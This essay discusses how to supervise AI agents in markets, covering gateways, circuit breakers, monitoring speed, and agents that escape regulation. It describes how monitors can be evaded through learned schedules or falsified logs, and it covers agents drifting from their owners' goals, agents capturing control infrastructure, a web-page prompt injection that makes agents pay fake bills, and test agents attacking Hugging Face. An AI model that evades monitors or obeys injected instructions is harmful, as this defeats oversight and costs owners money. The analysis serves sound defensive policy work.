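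| Refusal | Block an unregistered agent or an order above its limit | A gateway that agents can't bypass |
| Guarantee | Pay the supplier if the buyer can't | A bank or insurer for single trades; a central counterparty for many linked debts |

A guarantee matters most when payment comes long after agreement. A derivative may run for ten years, but an agent that pays when it orders leaves no debt to guarantee. Companies that buy from one another on 30-day invoices build up debts, and a clearing house could net those whether or not agents placed the orders.

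Mutual guarantees also protect poorly against a shared fault. Suppose all 1,000 companies with purchasing agents joined a clearing house, and each could fail owing $20,000 more than its margin. A default fund that covered the two largest failures would hold $40,000. If a fault in model A led all 600 of its users to order more than they could pay for, the loss would be $12 million, or 300 times the fund. The other 400 companies would have to pay about $30,000 each to cover the rest.

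### Insulated markets and controlled gateways

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, concentrates on the other four jobs. It describes linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. The researchers call such a market permeable to the extent that trouble inside it can affect the ordinary economy, or the reverse. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge if nobody designs the markets deliberately. No company can prevent this alone, because permeability depends on what all of them do.

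One way to insulate the market would be to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose purchasing agents paid in tokens, and everyone together could exchange at most $1 million of tokens for dollars per day. A thief who took over hundreds of agents could get no more than $1 million out on the first day. But suppliers who had sold $3 million of timber would need at least three days to get their money.

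In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) go further because they worry that many limited agents could together reach a general intelligence that none has alone. Agents would get outside information only through vetted gateways, and people would check payments, code and messages before these affected the real world. Internal firewalls would separate groups of agents, so that an agent that can run code, for example, could reach one that can read private data only through a monitored gateway.

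Both papers use identity, reputation and audit to control what happens inside the market. Every agent would carry a cryptographic identifier, which the second paper ties to a legal owner. After a successful sale, a marketplace could sign a digital certificate that later buyers could verify. If an agent cheated, the market could revoke its identity and seize a bond its owner had paid in advance. Records that nobody can alter would let investigators trace the harm. Automated monitors would flag suspicious trades, a second automated layer could pause them, and people would decide the hardest cases. The law might also forbid trade with unregistered agents.

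Tomašev and colleagues concede that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". The later paper calls this the leakage problem, because agents are valuable for their ability to affect the world, and any channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. It also says that human checks may become impractical at high volumes. For example, if 1,000 purchasing agents each place 40 orders a day and a check takes six minutes, checking every order takes 4,000 hours a day. That would require 667 people each doing six hours of checks a day, or two people for every three agents. Checking only the largest 1% of orders would take about seven people, but an attacker could then split a theft into small, unchecked orders.

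Neither paper shows where to strike the balance. Tomašev and colleagues want to begin with prototypes in narrow, controllable settings and acknowledge that many of their measures aren't fully developed yet.

### What payment companies have built

The payment schemes of 2025 and 2026 already do some of these jobs. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a digital credential tied to a specific user, and *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) reports that agents must be registered and verified before they can transact on Mastercard's network. Visa has a similar product. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals mainly with consent. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* explains that AP2 uses two mandates, which together prove what the shopper authorised. The shopper signs an "intent mandate" that can set a price limit and other conditions, and a "cart mandate" then fixes the exact item and price.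 The agent can generate the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the intent mandate.

Another protocol, x402, began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and lets software pay over the internet. *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026) reports that a nonprofit foundation now maintains it and that its backers include American Express, Mastercard, Visa and the payment company Stripe.

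These schemes implement much of the proposed identity and audit system, but they don't insulate the wider economy from agents, since an agent with a Mastercard credential spends ordinary money at ordinary shops. Tomašev and colleagues also want gateways to limit what goes through, whereas payment companies earn more when they process more transactions.

Card networks already resemble clearing houses for banks, because they net what banks owe each other and generally cover the loss if a bank fails to pay. They do not guarantee that an agent does its job, so this protection does not help a furniture maker whose agent has paid for the wrong timber.

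There is also little experience to judge them by. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents had so far mainly made recommendations, while people still carried out the transactions. She listed consent to multiple transactions, disputes and liability as open questions. In October, Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) promoted a version called Agent Pay for Machines, so the companies expect some payments to happen without people.

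### When one agent hires another

Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays a translation agent $5 to read a supplier's contract. The translation agent misses a clause about minimum orders, and the furniture maker has to buy $20,000 of timber it doesn't need.

A clearing house could process the $5 payment but could do little about the translation. If it became the seller, as it does with derivatives, it would owe the furniture maker a correct translation that it couldn't produce. It also couldn't net the task, because a translation, a price search and a piece of code don't cancel out as debts of $100, $90 and $80 do. Initial margin depends on how far a price might move, and a half-finished translation has no market price. If the translation agent failed halfway, nobody would bid for its position the way banks bid for Lehman's swaps.

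Finance has the same limit. Most of the insurer AIG's credit default swaps were not standard, so a clearing house would never have cleared them, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2009) report on Duffie and Zhu's work. Those swaps helped bring AIG down in 2008. The riskiest tasks delegated to agents may likewise be the least standard.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest instead that software release the payment only after an AI judge has compared the finished task with the agreed terms. For risky tasks, the hired agent would also have to post a bond. Withholding the payment protects the $5, and a large enough bond could cover the $20,000. But both depend on the judge detecting the missing clause, and a judge that runs on the same base model as the translation agent may well miss it too. The judge should therefore use a different model, at least when a mistake would be expensive.

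Some agent transactions could become standard enough to clear. An hour of computing power on a given chip next Tuesday has a market price, and another provider could supply it. If agents began buying computing power months ahead, a clearing house could collect margin and net the contracts in the usual way.

### One gateway or several

If the law required all 1,000 purchasing agents to use the gateway that 800 already use, an outage would halt purchasing at 1,000 companies instead of 800. A mistake in the gateway's refusal rules could be as bad. If it wrongly listed model A as compromised, it would block 600 healthy agents.

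An intermediary can also add to stress even when it works as intended. After Britain's Brexit vote in 2016, five clearing houses made margin calls of about $27 billion, five times the daily average of the previous year. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* warns that such calls could force banks to sell assets, which would move prices further and lead to more calls. A gateway that raised every agent's deposit at the first sign of an attack could similarly leave many companies short of cash at once.

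Clearing houses tend to be few because netting works best in one place. Gateways that only check, record, pay and refuse have no such reason to merge, so a regulator could require several. As with backup models, each would need enough spare capacity to take on the others' customers, and they shouldn't share a cloud provider.

Refusal is the exception, because an agent blocked by one gateway would try the other. The gateways would need a shared list of blocked agents, and a wrong entry would apply at every gateway. The list should therefore name individual agents where possible, and blocking a whole model should require a second approval.

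Private ownership creates a different problem, because a gateway that charges per transaction loses a fee whenever it refuses one, and its owner may bear little of the harm from transactions it should have refused. When Aas defaulted, Nasdaq's own capital covered only 6% of the loss. BIS notes that some observers think competition may influence how clearing houses set margins. A gateway could also refuse too many transactions, for instance by blocking agents that run on a rival's model.

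PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to those who decide what the software may do. Competition between standards may limit that power for now. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Breeden worries about the opposite danger, fragmentation and "walled gardens". In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working on common protocols.

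A common protocol would make it easier to switch gateways, but it wouldn't settle who decides which agents may trade. Tomašev and colleagues admit that central infrastructure could be captured by powerful people or by the agents themselves, and that whoever took control could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. If a government makes gateways compulsory, it should at least require them to serve all qualified agents on equal terms, give reasons for each refusal and allow a quick appeal to someone outside the company. It could also supervise the largest gateways more strictly and require their owners' capital to absorb losses before customers' deposits do.

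## Supervision and circuit breakers at machine speed

A gateway can refuse a bad payment only if a person or a program recognises it in time. Bank supervisors mostly work more slowly. The largest American banks normally take a stress test once a year, and banks file many standard reports quarterly. If 1,000 purchasing agents each place five orders an hour during an eight-hour working day, they place about 2.5 million orders a quarter.

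Supervisors can rely on infrequent reports from banks because crises have usually taken days or weeks to unfold. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect AI to shorten this to minutes or hours. When a shock arrives, each bank has to decide whether to hold its assets or sell them, and the first to sell gets the best price. AI makes that decision faster. It may also absorb small shocks and make markets look calmer, so a supervisor could conclude that AI was making the system safer while a large crisis was becoming more likely.

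Firms can also prepare for a report whose date they know. The leverage ratio limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. European Union banks calculated it from quarter-end snapshots, which gave them a reason to shrink their balance sheets for a few days each quarter.

### Watching, intervening and reading the record

Supervisors could speed up in three ways. With real-time monitoring, they watch agents' activity as it happens. With automatic intervention, a program stops or slows the agents when a measure passes a preset limit. With embedded supervision, a program reads the market's transaction record to check whether firms are following the rules, so the firms don't have to file a report.

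Auer (2019), in *Embedded supervision*, proposed this last method for markets that record trades on a shared digital ledger. If a bank held loans in the form of digital tokens, a program could read its balances, apply the risk weights and work out whether it had enough capital. Cryptography could show the supervisor the bank's totals without revealing single trades. Auer sets four conditions:

- **Legal backing.** The ledger can prove that a token changed hands, but only the law can guarantee that its holder owns the loan or building it stands for.
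- **Final transactions.** If no central body guarantees that a trade is final, reversing it must never be profitable. Verifiers put up money that they lose if they reverse a trade, and this stake has to exceed what anyone could gain from a reversal.
- **Allowance for cheating.** Supervision gives firms a new reason to falsify the ledger. If a reversal would gain a firm $3 million, and hiding the trade from the supervisor would save it another $1 million, the stake should exceed $4 million.
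- **Low compliance costs.** Small firms must be able to afford to take part.

A payment gateway for agents could meet the second condition more simply, because it keeps a central record and the law can make its payments final. A program could then check every order against the agent's spending limit within moments. But if an agent ordered 40 boxes of screws when its owner wanted 40 screws, the record would show only the order.

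Embedded supervision also covers only regulated firms, and managers would still have to report any business they did off the ledger. It does not cover a furniture maker, or the contacts that agents make with each other while they run. Supervisors cannot stop anything just by reading the ledger, although Auer would let them attach circuit-breaker rules to the contracts on it.

### The flash crash of 2010

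Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. American stock markets adopted them after the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% in one day in October 1987. On 6 May 2010 the Dow suddenly plunged, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. It was down 9.2% at its lowest, but the first halt required a 10% fall, so the circuit breaker was not triggered. The stock exchange IEX (2020) recalls a consensus that a halt would have been better.

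A smaller device did fire. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators then lowered the market-wide thresholds and based them on the S&P 500, which covers more companies than the Dow. The rules now depend on how far the index has fallen since the previous day's close:

- A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes.
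- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. On 16 March 2020, when the previous close was 2,711, Fortune (2020) put the first two thresholds at about 2,521 and 2,359.

A trading halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling and gives buyers time to appear, but it does little about a fault at a single firm. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, while the market as a whole kept working. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), writing for the EU's securities markets authority, cite both Knight Capital and the flash crash as examples of why trading venues need safeguards.

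### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold. China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes a study by Hui Chen of MIT and three co-authors. In their model, a halt prevents investors from adjusting their holdings when news arrives. Investors therefore want fewer shares as a halt approaches, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. In S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold for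 a halt. Some of this could happen without a circuit breaker, because markets are usually more volatile after a large fall.

The evidence for a magnet effect in March 2020, when the 7% halt was triggered four times in ten days, is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, but it also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that the market stabilised near the threshold on three of the four days. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group, concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm.

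Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the question. Nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a circuit breaker. The Chinese case and Chen's results support the narrower conclusion that a threshold should be well outside the market's normal movements.

AI agents could strengthen a magnet effect because they can act on a published threshold within seconds. Deposits are the most worrying case. If a bank froze withdrawals once 10% of its deposits had left in an hour, an agent looking after a customer's savings would have good reason to withdraw them at 5%. Purchasing agents would have less reason to rush if urgent orders could still go through during a halt.

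### A trigger without a price index

A share index is a convenient trigger for a circuit breaker because many kinds of bad news push it down. Purchasing agents have no such index, and a supervisor who picked a single substitute could easily stop them at the wrong time.

In the earlier example, a faulty update makes model A request boxes instead of single items in 5% of its orders. If a normal order is worth $1,000 and a box holds 12 items, a wrong order is worth $12,000. The table compares this fault with a real shortage, in which every agent orders three times as much as usual, and with a leak of confidential prices.

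| Possible trigger | Faulty update to A | Real shortage | Leak of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders an hour | No change | No change | No change |
| Total value of orders | Up 33% | Up 200% | No change |
| Average order from A's users, relative to other agents | Up 55% | No change | No change |

A halt triggered by a 25% rise in total value would catch the faulty update, but it would also stop all purchasing in a shortage, when the companies most need supplies. The supervisor could avoid this by comparing agents running on A with other agents and stopping only the unusually large orders from A's agents. This requires a register of which agents run on which model. The comparison would also miss a fault in the invoice library, which agents on all three models use, unless the supervisor separately compared agents that use the library with those that don't.

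No measure of orders would reveal the leak, so agents need several circuit breakers, each tied to one kind of harm and able to stop one node. Chen similarly advises looking for direct signs of disorderly trading in stock markets, because a large fall in prices may simply reflect bad news.

### Breeden's speech in June 2026

At a European Central Bank conference on 30 June 2026, Breeden discussed stopping AI agents across the whole market. She said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. She said more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed but did not specify them.

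Trading firms still seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. But Breeden warned that herding by trading agents could do more damage if the agents' goals had drifted from those their owners set. She argued that supervisors therefore need to ask whether the system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

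She suggested that the Bank's simulations of herding could also explore whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She proposed no threshold. For monitoring, she raised the possibility of a "digital twin", a computer model of the whole financial system in which supervisors could watch simulated firms interact.

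Cyber attacks were her most immediate concern. AI was finding many software weaknesses, and firms had to install fixes quickly because attackers could study a published fix to learn how to exploit systems that still lacked it. But a rushed fix can cause an outage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

She then asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Her precedent was Power Banking, a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022 to keep essential bank services running through wartime blackouts. Other options were to give key firms completely separate backup systems or require them to be able to rebuild core systems quickly from scratch.

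Breeden raised these as options for recovering from cyber attacks, but they would also make it safer to halt an agent. If a bank had to stop the agent that ran its payments, another bank could pay wages and let customers withdraw cash. The second bank would need up-to-date account records in a format it could read, and enough spare capacity for the extra customers. The second bank would be little help if its own payments agent ran on the same faulty model.

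### How fast a monitor has to be

In their fourth chapter, Nagaraj and Lee examine when an automatic stop can work. They imagine an agent whose risk drifts towards a limit, such as a trading agent that keeps borrowing more. Monitors take imperfect readings at regular intervals. Once the evidence is strong enough, a controller slows the agent down or reverses its actions. The stop can work only if detection and reaction together take less time than the drift towards the limit.

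Detection usually takes more than one reading, because a controller that reacted to every odd reading would keep raising false alarms. The average detection time is

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/D)

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerance for false alarms and D is how much information each reading gives. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, Δ is 0.1 seconds, α is 0.001 and D is 0.2. Detection takes the equivalent of about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, and reaction takes another 0.05 seconds. The agent needs 20 seconds to reach its limit, so the controller stops it less than a fifth of the way there. With a reading only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

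Even one reading a second would be too slow, because the 35 readings needed for detection would take 35 seconds. Readings can be at most about 0.57 seconds apart to satisfy the condition, and the agent would still reach its limit at least half the time. If each reading gave ten times as much information, detection would take about four readings, so one every four seconds would be enough.

Nagaraj and Lee also recommend monitoring what an agent tries to do. If a gateway blocks every oversized order, the completed orders look normal even while the agent keeps trying to place more. But a fault that comes and goes faster than the detection time can still escape notice.

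### Faults that no monitor can see

Faster readings don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors all count how often it deletes or overwrites files, but don't record which files. The agent could switch from changing scratch copies to changing the company's live software without affecting the count. Adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help, but one that recorded file names could catch the switch. Similarly, monitors that only count purchase orders can't detect the confusion between single items and boxes.

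Monitors can also share errors. If N monitors are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their readings reduces the error variance to

r + (1 − r)/N

times that of a single monitor. With five independent monitors, the figure is 0.2. If r is 0.5, it is 0.6, and it never falls below 0.5 however many monitors the supervisor adds. Five programs that all read the same activity log are a practical example, because an attacker who falsifies the log misleads all five.

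If six monitors all take a reading at the same moment once a minute, an agent goes unobserved for up to 60 seconds. Spacing the readings evenly cuts the gap to 10 seconds, but an attacker could learn the schedule. Adding some randomness to each reading time makes the schedule harder to exploit and keeps the gap below 20 seconds.

### Harm that is complete at once

Nagaraj and Lee's claim that monitoring cannot change the chance of an irreversible disaster comes from the same chapter. Suppose such an event happens on average once in 1,000 days. The chance of at least one in 250 working days is then 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. In their model, this chance stays the same however many monitors the supervisor has, unless the supervisor prevents the action in advance.

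The chapter's results depend on these assumptions:

- Two or three numbers are enough to describe an agent's risk. When it behaves well, they vary randomly around a normal level.
- Misbehaviour shows up only as a steady drift in those numbers. It doesn't make them more erratic.
- An attacker may choose the kind of drift that the monitors are worst at detecting.
- The readings don't happen to coincide with a regular cycle in the agent's behaviour and so miss it.
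- Irreversible harm takes no time, and its probability depends only on what the agent is able to do.

Nagaraj and Lee call their description of an agent a deliberate caricature, and all the numbers are illustrative. The simulations confirm that the mathematics is right, but they don't show that real agents drift this way. To use the speed condition, a supervisor would need to know how quickly a real agent moves from its first mistake to serious harm.

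The assumption about irreversible harm is especially doubtful for a circuit breaker, because a switched-off agent can't send anything. The claim also concerns the chance of at least one irreversible event. Suppose a fault in model A leads 600 agents to make irreversible payments to a fraudster over a morning. A halt after the tenth payment would not recover the first ten, but it could prevent the other 590. If all 600 agents paid in the same second, no halt could help unless the payments had to wait before becoming final.

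### What it costs to stop

A 15-minute halt in stock trading hurts investors who have good reasons to trade, but few of them suffer serious harm. Halting AI agents could be much worse, because some may be paying wages or ordering anaesthetic for a hospital, and the harm grows with every hour they are off. A supervisor would need to know what each agent does before deciding whether it is safe to stop it.

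False alarms add to the cost. Suppose a serious fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and a circuit breaker catches 95% of such faults but also fires on 1% of ordinary days. The circuit breaker would then cause about ten false halts for every real fault it caught. If each false halt cost the 1,000 companies $200,000 in total, the circuit breaker would be worthwhile only if catching a real fault saved them more than about $2 million.

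A partial stop is often better. A gateway could lower the spending limit for agents on model A and let urgent orders through once an employee approved them. It could also require the agents to switch to another model if that model had enough capacity.

When trading resumes after a halt, the gateway should release the waiting orders in stages, starting with the urgent ones. After a four-hour halt, 1,000 agents that each place five orders an hour would have 20,000 orders waiting. Sending them all at once would overwhelm suppliers and might set off the circuit breaker again.

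### When supervisors use AI themselves

If people are too slow to contain an AI crisis, supervisors may want AI of their own. Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking supervisors' AI systems directly to those of banks. A supervisor could query each bank's system about how it would react to a fall in prices, then combine the responses and look for signs that the systems would all sell together. The banks would not have to hand over their underlying data. The responses would be useful only if they matched how the banks' systems behaved in a real crisis.

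Danielsson and Uthemann also want central banks to lend automatically when market measures reach set levels. They argue that waiting for a human decision could make a crisis more likely, because a bank's AI may sell sooner if it expects the central bank to respond late. Banks would have to provide collateral, so that the promise of a loan did not encourage them to take too much risk. In a bank run, automatic lending may work better than a freeze on withdrawals, because it gives the bank cash to pay depositors, who then have less reason to rush to withdraw. However, it would not fix a faulty model.

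Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that a central bank's AI could choose the best response and carry it out, either by itself or under human supervision. This conflicts with their warning that AI, which learns from past data, is least reliable when it matters most. A central bank might come to trust its AI with this role after years of good performance in calm markets, just before a crisis unlike any in the training data.

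Supervisors' systems may also share faults with the agents they watch, especially if public bodies buy AI from the same few vendors as banks, as Danielsson and Uthemann expect. If a supervisor used model A to check orders placed by other copies of A, it might approve every wrong order. Even a different model can have the same weaknesses if its developer trained it on similar data. A fixed rule, such as a cap on the number of screws a furniture maker can order in a day, would be less flexible but would not depend on any AI model reading the order correctly.

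## Agents outside the reach of supervision

A cap on orders works only for agents that a supervisor can find, and owners who dislike the cap have a reason to move their agents elsewhere. Bank supervisors face the same problem. Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that any rule strict enough to matter penalises firms inside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of the activities a supervisor covers. Business then flows to competitors just outside it.

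Brunnermeier and colleagues, including Goodhart, add in a 2009 report that regulated firms avoid rules by setting up unregulated associates. They suggest that if a supervisor finds no firm trying to avoid a rule, the rule may have no effect.

### Shadow banking

Shadow banks do some of a bank's work, such as making long loans with money they borrow for short periods, but they aren't subject to a bank's rules. Before 2008, many banks set up shadow banks called conduits and structured investment vehicles. A bank that kept $100 million of company loans needed $8 million of capital at the 8% minimum. If it moved the loans to a conduit, it needed little or no capital, even if it promised to lend to the conduit whenever other lenders withdrew. Those lenders withdrew in 2007, and much of the risk returned to the banks.

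The boundary also made the panic worse. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe how money moves to the unregulated sector in good times and rushes back to the protected sector in a crisis. The firms it leaves have to sell assets at whatever price they can get.

Economists have measured this kind of migration. In 2013 American regulators told banks to be more careful with leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have heavy debts. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and that leveraged lending moved to nonbank lenders. These lenders were no more careless than banks, but they borrowed more from banks afterwards, possibly to fund the new loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks.

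When activity moves beyond a rule's reach, the rule usually becomes weaker but still has some effect. When British supervisors raised capital requirements, the banks they regulated lent less, but branches of foreign banks lent more. *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) estimated that this extra lending offset about a third of the reduction. *From Banks to Nonbanks* (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) studied large corporate loans by lenders from 22 countries. It found that after macroprudential rules tightened, nonbanks gained market share but did not lend more in absolute terms.

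Agents could leave supervision faster than loans did, because an owner may need to change only a few settings to switch an agent from model A to an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run a copy. Suppose supervision adds $2,500 a year to the cost of an agent on model A, and running an open-weight model costs $1,500 more in equipment and staff time. The owner saves $1,000 a year by switching.

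A crisis could also push companies toward agents that supervisors can't control. If a supervisor halted model A, companies that still needed supplies would have a reason to switch to a model that nobody could halt. Frightened bank depositors, by contrast, move their money into the protected sector.

### Five kinds of agent that escape

Agents can escape supervision for very different reasons, and most still depend on something that a supervisor can observe or reach.

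| Agents | Compute | Payments | Identity | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted on an open-weight model | Visible if the owner rents chips, but not on a home computer | The owner's bank sees each payment | The bank knows the owner, but perhaps not that an agent is acting | Only the owner, if the agent runs at home |
| Used by staff without approval | The model's provider has usage records | The employer can check expenses and accounts | The employer can check staff devices | The provider or the employer's network |
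| Internal to a developer | Large data centres, which are hard to hide | Often none | A named company | The developer or its cloud company |
| Hosted abroad | Only through foreign authorities | Domestic banks and gateways can refuse them | Depends on foreign company records | Only through foreign authorities |
| No traceable owner | The cloud company, if there is one | Visible at a bank, harder to trace in cryptocurrency | An account name or cryptographic key | The hosting company can switch off the server |

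Self-hosted agents are the hardest to control because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that releasing the weights of a dangerous model therefore creates an irreversible risk of misuse. Self-hosting does help stability in one way, because a developer can't break every copy at once with a faulty update, the way model A's developer did in the stress-test example. But the developer also can't get an urgent fix to every copy.

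Agents that staff use without approval weaken a basic assumption of regulation. Reed and colleagues cite the argument that an organisation can coherently be held accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. An employer has neither when it doesn't know an agent exists. It can still search its own network, which an outside supervisor can't, though a strict ban may push staff to use agents on their own phones.

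A developer's internal systems are easy to locate, but few rules cover them. Mehta notes that the EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development but leaves tools that a laboratory never intends to sell largely unregulated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Agents hosted abroad can still harm domestic businesses, so experience with foreign banks is less reassuring here than usual. Brunnermeier and colleagues recall that British regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large London office project, because British banks weren't exposed to the losses. A foreign agent that sends false orders to British suppliers harms them wherever its server is. British authorities could block its payments, but they would need another country's help to switch it off.

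Nobody has a reliable count of these agents, and the available figures measure different things. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps, spread quickly in January 2026. By the end of that month Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 21,000 copies that outsiders could reach. The scan would have missed copies behind an ordinary home router, so the true number was probably much higher. But many owners connected OpenClaw to a commercial model, so their agents still depended on a company that a supervisor could approach.

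Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened the same month and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind them, an average of 88 accounts each, and that Moltbook did not check whether an account belonged to an AI. A supervisor who relied on the number of accounts would have badly misjudged the number of owners, and perhaps the number of agents too.

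An October 2025 survey for Microsoft found that 71% of British employees had used consumer AI tools without their employer's approval. This is weak evidence about agents because it includes chatbots and because Microsoft sells the approved alternatives.

### How long a capability threshold holds

A supervisor might cover only the most capable models and accept that small agents will escape supervision. This works as long as people can't download an equally capable model.

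In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index of many capability tests, then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

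The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train for, and that the leading laboratories don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months rather than four. But it warns that the outside companies running open-weight models for private tests may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

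The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

If a supervisor applied strict rules to every closed model at least as capable as the best one on 1 January, anyone could download a rough equivalent by about 1 May, on Epoch's main estimate. Supervisors often need longer than that to act. The grace period in the American council's 2026 proposal, for example, is 180 days. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year, so by the following January the equivalent might run on a home computer.

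A lag of a few months can still help defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which they can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards. The supervisor could also extend its rules to open-weight developers and require tests before release, since nobody can stop a dangerous model from spreading afterward. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't yet cover open-source ones. Stricter rules would have a drawback, because defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

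### Entities, activities and access points

Rules can apply to a type of company, to an activity regardless of who does it, or to a point that agents must pass through to reach the rest of the economy. Suppose 5,000 people run the same open-weight agent at home to pay their bills. A thief hides an instruction on a web page that the agents read, and each agent pays a fake energy bill of $400. The losses total $2 million, but no single household has lost enough to interest a financial supervisor.

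An entity rule, such as a bank licence or the designation of a laboratory, would not work for the households, because no authority could license 5,000 of them and none is important by itself. The rule could cover the model's developer, but the developer may be abroad and can't change copies that people have already downloaded. If volunteers wrote the agent's software, regulating them would be as hard as regulating the volunteers behind the invoice library. An entity rule can therefore require better testing before release, but it can do little on the day of the theft.

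An activity rule would cover anyone whose agent makes payments. It might require the owner's approval before an agent pays a new recipient. Owners couldn't avoid it by changing models or setting up another company. But an inspector who visited 100 homes a year would need 50 years to see them all, so the rule would rely mainly on owners choosing to obey it. If 80% did, 1,000 agents would still pay the thief, and the loss would be $400,000.

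An access rule would require banks to hold any payment from an agent to a new recipient until the owner confirmed it. The supervisor would then deal with perhaps 20 banks instead of 5,000 homes. However, an agent that logs in with its owner's password looks much like the owner. If the banks recognised 70% of the agents, the other 1,500 would pay $600,000 in total.

The two rules work better together. If banks were no more likely to miss the agents of owners who disobeyed than those of other owners, only 300 payments would get through, and the loss would be $120,000. But owners who ignore one rule may also hide their agents from their banks. If all 1,000 of them did, the access rule would not reduce the loss, which would still be $400,000.

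Brunnermeier and colleagues advise putting the regulatory boundary where customers can't easily substitute one side for the other, which is a good argument for access rules. A boundary between supervised and open-weight models fails this test because an owner can easily switch between them. A boundary between ordinary bank payments and other kinds of money does better, since most energy companies and timber suppliers want to be paid through a bank.

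Courts can also act as an access point. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that in several European countries a lender can repossess a home only for a first mortgage on a national register, which discourages borrowers from avoiding limits by taking out second mortgages or borrowing abroad. Similarly, a law could make orders from unregistered agents non-binding on the buyer. Suppliers would then check for registration, even when the agent ran abroad or had no traceable owner. The check would have to be quick and free, or small suppliers would skip it and ship goods to buyers who could refuse to pay.

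Owners also need a reason to register their agents. Deposit insurance helps banks borrow cheaply from savers, which makes up for some of the cost of regulation. Similarly, banks could promise to refund fraud losses only to customers whose agents were registered.

Access rules cover harms that involve payments much better than other harms. An agent that leaks data or breaks into a computer may never use a bank. Cloud and internet companies might notice it, but neither can easily tell an agent's traffic from a person's.

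### A moving perimeter

Mehta proposes a regulatory perimeter that covers only frontier projects and the main providers of computing power, and that shifts as AI advances. Small and open-source projects would have little paperwork, which Mehta hopes will discourage developers from working in secret.

Mehta gives three reasons for starting with the systems that laboratories use internally. Laboratories often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them. Most product regulation applies only at release, so few rules cover this internal use and a trial there would not duplicate existing rules. Laboratories also have the most direct control over internal use.

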